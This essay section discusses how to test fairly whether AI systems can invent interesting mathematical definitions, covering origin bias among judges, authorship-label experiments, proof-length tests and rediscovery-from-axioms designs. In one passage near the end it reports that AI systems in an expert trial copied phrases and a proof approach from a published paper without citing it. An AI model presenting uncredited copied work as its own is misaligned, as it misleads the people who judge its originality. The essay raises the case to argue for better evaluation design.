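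It may be hard to keep the judges from recognizing AI work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that AI proofs cite more distant results than human ones, with an average citation distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3. Readers could sometimes recognize even the output of a much simpler program, described by Ganesalingam and Gowers in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013). They designed it to solve elementary problems and write up the solutions as a person might. According to The Aperiodical's *Results of Gowers' mathematical writing experiment*, Gowers showed readers each of the program's proofs with two human versions and asked for comments. Only later did he reveal that a computer had written some of the proofs and ask which ones. About half of the voters chose correctly, where guessing would give a third, and some were sure that a human version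 was the computer's.

One editor could rewrite all 40 definitions in the same style to make their origins harder to recognize. The researchers could also ask the judges at the end to guess each definition's origin, and check whether the results hold for those who guessed wrong. Mixing human and AI work could exaggerate the effect of a label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing both human and AI work. Some judges should therefore believe that all the definitions have the same origin.

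The wording of the question put to judges also matters. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) imagines two identical papers, one written without AI and one entirely by AI, and suggests that they differ in their relationship to human mathematical practice. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that an AI-generated proof has no value unless it stimulates the engagement with other mathematicians that human work does. On such views, a judge could rate the AI paper lower as a contribution to the community without being prejudiced. Because the judges here are assessing an ability, it would be better to ask them what they expect to prove with the definition. The answer doesn't depend on who wrote the definition, although a judge who is unsure might reasonably use the author's record as a clue.

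Much of the organization for such a trial already exists. In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave AI-written solutions random animal names and had 30 experts referee them, partly for new ideas (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The names hid which system had written each solution, but all the solutions came from AI, so the exercise could not measure origin bias. The organizers had a human solution to every problem and could have mixed those in. They said they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce useful definitions or frameworks, so a test of those would need a new design.

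### What labels do to judgements

In November 2026, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues reported in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that they knew of no study testing whether a statement about AI use by itself changes how a human reviewer rates a paper. The closest experiments with mathematicians used the names of respected authors. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran three of these for *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, with 190, 71 and 214 research mathematicians. Participants all read the same arguments, but only some saw the source's name. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gowers's name made a rough argument about the digits of π about 8 points more persuasive. In the first experiment, J. E. Littlewood's name added 17 points to an argument from a picture. Naming the source made no significant difference for formal proofs, even when the source was George Pólya.

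Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's name affects readers only if they are still uncertain after reading the argument. Mathematicians can check a proof, but they can rarely be certain that a new definition will matter, so labels may affect judgements of definitions more. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, the *Proofs from the Book* label raised pure mathematicians' average beauty rating from 10.55 to 12.69 on a scale from 4 to 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.71 to 3.58 points, so the effect could be small or substantial.

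Experiments on scientific writing do not show a consistent penalty for AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had researchers edit human-written and AI-generated abstracts, and told only some of them which kind they had. Expert reviewers who did not know the source were no less likely to accept the edited AI-generated abstracts than the edited human-written ones. *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024) varied both the true and the stated author of a tip. The true author made no difference to students' scores, but students scored higher when they believed a language model had written the tip, perhaps because they read it more critically.

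The largest body of evidence concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated writing lower if they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it, by an average of 6.2% according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) comes closer to the crossed design, because its 556 participants saw human and AI texts with no labels, true labels or false ones. Labels shifted preferences towards writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, an effect that is small by the usual standard (Cohen's *h* = 0.28).

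Experiments on other creative work have found similar results, with exceptions. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites an experiment in which people found the same paintings less beautiful and less profound when they were labelled as made by AI. But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the label had no reliable effect on how creative, original or enjoyable 254 people considered a very short story. It did change how long they thought the story had taken to write, and people who inferred more effort enjoyed it more. Mathematicians might similarly admire a definition less if they think it took no effort.

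These results apply only loosely to mathematics, because most of the judges of creative writing were not experts and a reader cannot test a story by trying to prove something with it. If the 6.2% penalty applied to mathematicians, a definition that deserved 60 points would get about 56. That could decide between two definitions of similar quality, but if a definition were as useful as that of a group, at least some of the people who tried it would probably notice. Origin bias could do more harm by stopping mathematicians from reading a machine's definitions at all, and a trial that pays people to read them would not measure this effect.

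Replacing the human judges with AI would not remove the bias. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, authorship labels shifted AI judges' preferences by 34.3 percentage points, more than twice as much as people's. Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate 150 machine-learning papers, changing only the statement about AI use. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the reviewer and how it was asked.

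### Later use and shorter proofs

One test that depends less on opinion is to wait and see whether mathematicians use a concept, particularly in subjects its inventor was not working on. The long wait is a serious drawback, given how long people ignored Grassmann's algebra. Use also depends on publicity, and a definition from a famous AI proof will get more attention than one in an obscure paper. Mathematicians who distrust AI may also avoid its definitions. A fair test would therefore compare AI definitions with human ones published at the same time and with similar publicity. It should also count papers written by AI systems separately, since a system could cite its own definition thousands of times.

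*What the Machine Invented* (2026) begins the search for such concepts by extracting candidate new tools from 38 families of results in OpenAI's October 2026 release. In one case study, a tool called signed restriction helped prove a further theorem. This is encouraging, but the same paper both singled out the tool and reported the theorem, so the result is not yet evidence that other mathematicians want the tool. The search for earlier versions of the tools was also incomplete, so some may not be new.

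A faster test is whether one system's definition shortens another system's proofs. Suppose 50 theorems need 400 lines of proof each, or 20,000 in all. With the definition, the second system needs 340 lines each, plus 300 lines to introduce the definition and prove its basic properties, for a total of 17,300 and a saving of 2,700. Whoever chooses the theorems has to do so before seeing the definition, so they can't pick ones that suit it. The second system should also try the same theorems with a plinth-style definition and with a good human one, several times each, because proof length will vary from run to run.

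Nobody appears to have done this experiment. A good definition could fail it because AI systems tend to rebuild arguments from the foundations, which might lead the second system to ignore the new concept. A definition could also pass too easily if many of the theorems shared one difficult proof and the definition gave away its key step. And if both systems learned from the same human texts, they may share human habits, so a definition that helped both wouldn't necessarily help a very different mind.

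This test and the blind trial would be more informative together than separately. If mathematicians rated a definition as dull under both labels, but it shortened proofs for several different systems across several subjects, that would be good evidence that their standard is parochial, and evidence against the claim that the inventor lacked the ability. If they rated it as dull and it didn't shorten proofs, its defenders would need to show that it was useful in some other way.

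### Rediscovery without the answers

In an exchange with Benson-Tilsen on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed a test that denies a system human mathematics. The system would have no training on human text. It would start from the standard axioms of set theory and could generate its own practice problems, but not with the help of human mathematical ideas beyond those axioms. The reader first suggested testing it on Olympiad problems, then asked whether it could prove Cantor's theorem, which says that no set can be matched one-to-one with the collection of all its subsets. The proof takes three steps:

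1. Suppose somebody assigns a subset to each member of a set.
2. Let D be the collection of members that do not belong to their own assigned subset.
3. If D were the subset assigned to some member d, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not belong to D. This is impossible, so the assignment has left out D.

For example, assign {1} to both 1 and 2. Only 2 lies outside its own subset, so D is {2}, which nobody assigned.

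Benson-Tilsen agreed that success on the Olympiad version would be "really crazy to see" and would probably imply that the system could come up with interesting concepts. He was much less confident that success on Cantor's theorem would imply the same. His caution seems right, because the idea behind the proof is a single short formula that a system might find by trying many formulas. He said he would be really surprised if a system reinvented most of the definitions that mathematicians use, but less surprised if it reinvented a small selection of them.

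Deciding what the system must not know is also hard. Benson-Tilsen earlier suggested training a language model without any mention of angular momentum, then seeing whether it could learn the idea from a few examples. When a reader questioned this, he realized he had not decided whether to remove the cross product, an operation on vectors that textbooks now use to define angular momentum. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, so choosing one idea to remove does not determine which others to remove. Even the axioms of set theory reflect decades of human choices about what mathematics needs.

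If a system passed this test by reinventing groups, primes and many other central concepts, the claim that machines cannot originate concepts would be hard to defend. A pass would also suggest that our standard is less peculiar to humans than it looks, especially if systems with different axioms arrived at the same concepts. The researchers would have to list the target concepts beforehand and count how many other definitions the system had produced, because people could find almost anything in a long enough list. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might have had too little computing time or might have built useful mathematics that we didn't recognize.

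Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind for physics, which is to train a system only on what people knew before Einstein's theory of relativity and see whether it arrives at the theory. The advantage is that the result would not depend on taste, since anyone could check whether the system's equations give the right orbit for Mercury. Zahavy also argues from the discovery of relativity, but in this test a machine would actually attempt it.

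Still, the result could mislead us in either direction. A model might succeed only because later editions and notes revealed the answer, or because the question drew attention to gravity and acceleration. It might fail because there is far less text from before relativity than today's models learn from, and not because it is generally unable to form new concepts, though Benson-Tilsen would say that needing so much data is a symptom of that inability. The test is also weak evidence about whether AI can invent frameworks in mathematics, because mathematicians had already developed the geometry that Einstein used for general relativity. A closer equivalent would be to train a system on mathematics from before 1830, ask why some equations have no solution in radicals, and see whether it defines a group.

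| Test | If AI lacks the ability | If "interesting" is a human and social standard | If interest tracks real features | If human understanding is the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later use by mathematicians | Little use, even after decades | Use follows fashion and human needs | Good concepts spread to unrelated subjects | Use counts only if people understand more |
| Shorter proofs for another system | Little saving beyond the original problem | Some concepts that people find dull save a lot | Savings and human interest mostly go together | A saving is not enough |
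| Rediscovery from axioms | Few known concepts appear | Useful concepts appear, but often not ours | Many of our central concepts appear | No prediction |
| Rediscovery of relativity | Failure | Success is possible, because measurements decide | Success is possible | No prediction |

### Comparing AI with people fairly

Most mathematicians never originate a framework, so we cannot conclude much from the fact that an AI system has not done so. Suppose, for illustration, that one mathematician in 10,000 does it in a career. If AI systems were equally able and had done work equivalent to 1,000 careers, there would be about a 90% chance that none had produced a framework. More modest concepts make a better comparison, because ordinary mathematicians produce them regularly. Benson-Tilsen's test requires many concepts about as interesting as these, so an AI system could pass it without matching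 Galois.

We also have to decide which people to compare with AI. In his interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician, with particular strengths and weaknesses. He noted that only three or four models could solve mathematical problems reasonably well, and that they differed from each other much less than people do. It would be unfair to expect one model to match the best ideas of the whole profession. But if a company runs thousands of copies for months, comparing the result with one person's work would be too generous.

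The comparison should include failures as well as successes. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on a random sample of published conjectures, so no one can report only the ones that AI solved. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) likewise compare OpenAI's October results with the roughly 4,000 open problems the model attempted. They count 372 results, or about 9%, of which 63% were full solutions. To compare invented concepts, people and AI systems should work on the same topics, with similar freedom to choose what to study. The judges should then see a random sample of what each produced, because selecting the best of an AI's 1,000 definitions is a large part of the work.

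### Fixing the criterion in advance

People on the AI side of the debate often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Litt's description of a "mildly interesting" conjecture is a useful model for preventing this. Somebody must have stated the conjecture in print, at least one person must have been really interested in it, and Litt hopes that somebody has spent at least a few hours thinking about it. These are all facts about what people did before the AI tried the problem, so they don't depend on whether the solution later looks easy.

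Litt used the definition to predict that AI would resolve such conjectures within a year. He thought recent examples might already qualify, but wasn't sure they were interesting enough. Even this definition leaves some room for argument, mainly because "really interested" is vague. The results of 2026 have since exceeded its standard by a wide margin. Litt also warned against judging difficulty afterwards, because once a model finds a proof, people say, "Well, that wasn't that hard. I just pressed a button."

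A similar criterion for concepts could require that:

- an AI system introduced the definition without anyone supplying it;
- a literature search by independent experts found no earlier version;
- within five years, at least two groups unconnected with the developer used the definition to answer questions that were already in print before it appeared.

The last condition borrows Litt's main idea, because the existing questions show what people wanted to know before the definition could influence them. The numbers are arbitrary, but people can agree on them beforehand and apply them to human definitions too. If very few human definitions passed, the criterion would be too strict for judging whether AI has ordinary mathematical ability. The criterion would also miss concepts that are good mainly because they raise new questions, so failing it would not prove that a concept was poor.

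Changing a criterion after AI has met it can be legitimate, because people can discover that it measured the wrong thing. In the trial by Abouzaid and colleagues, three systems solved a problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had already published. Several of the solutions copied phrases from that paper without citing it. This is a good reason to require more than an unpublished problem when testing for new ideas. It concerns how the systems reached their solutions, so it would apply equally to a student who did the same thing.

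Rejecting the solutions only because a machine had found them would not be legitimate. Braverman argues that the community is entitled to value proofs less once they are easy to produce. Even so, people who change a criterion should not pretend that they never held the old one. They can propose a harder test, as long as they state it before the next result arrives.
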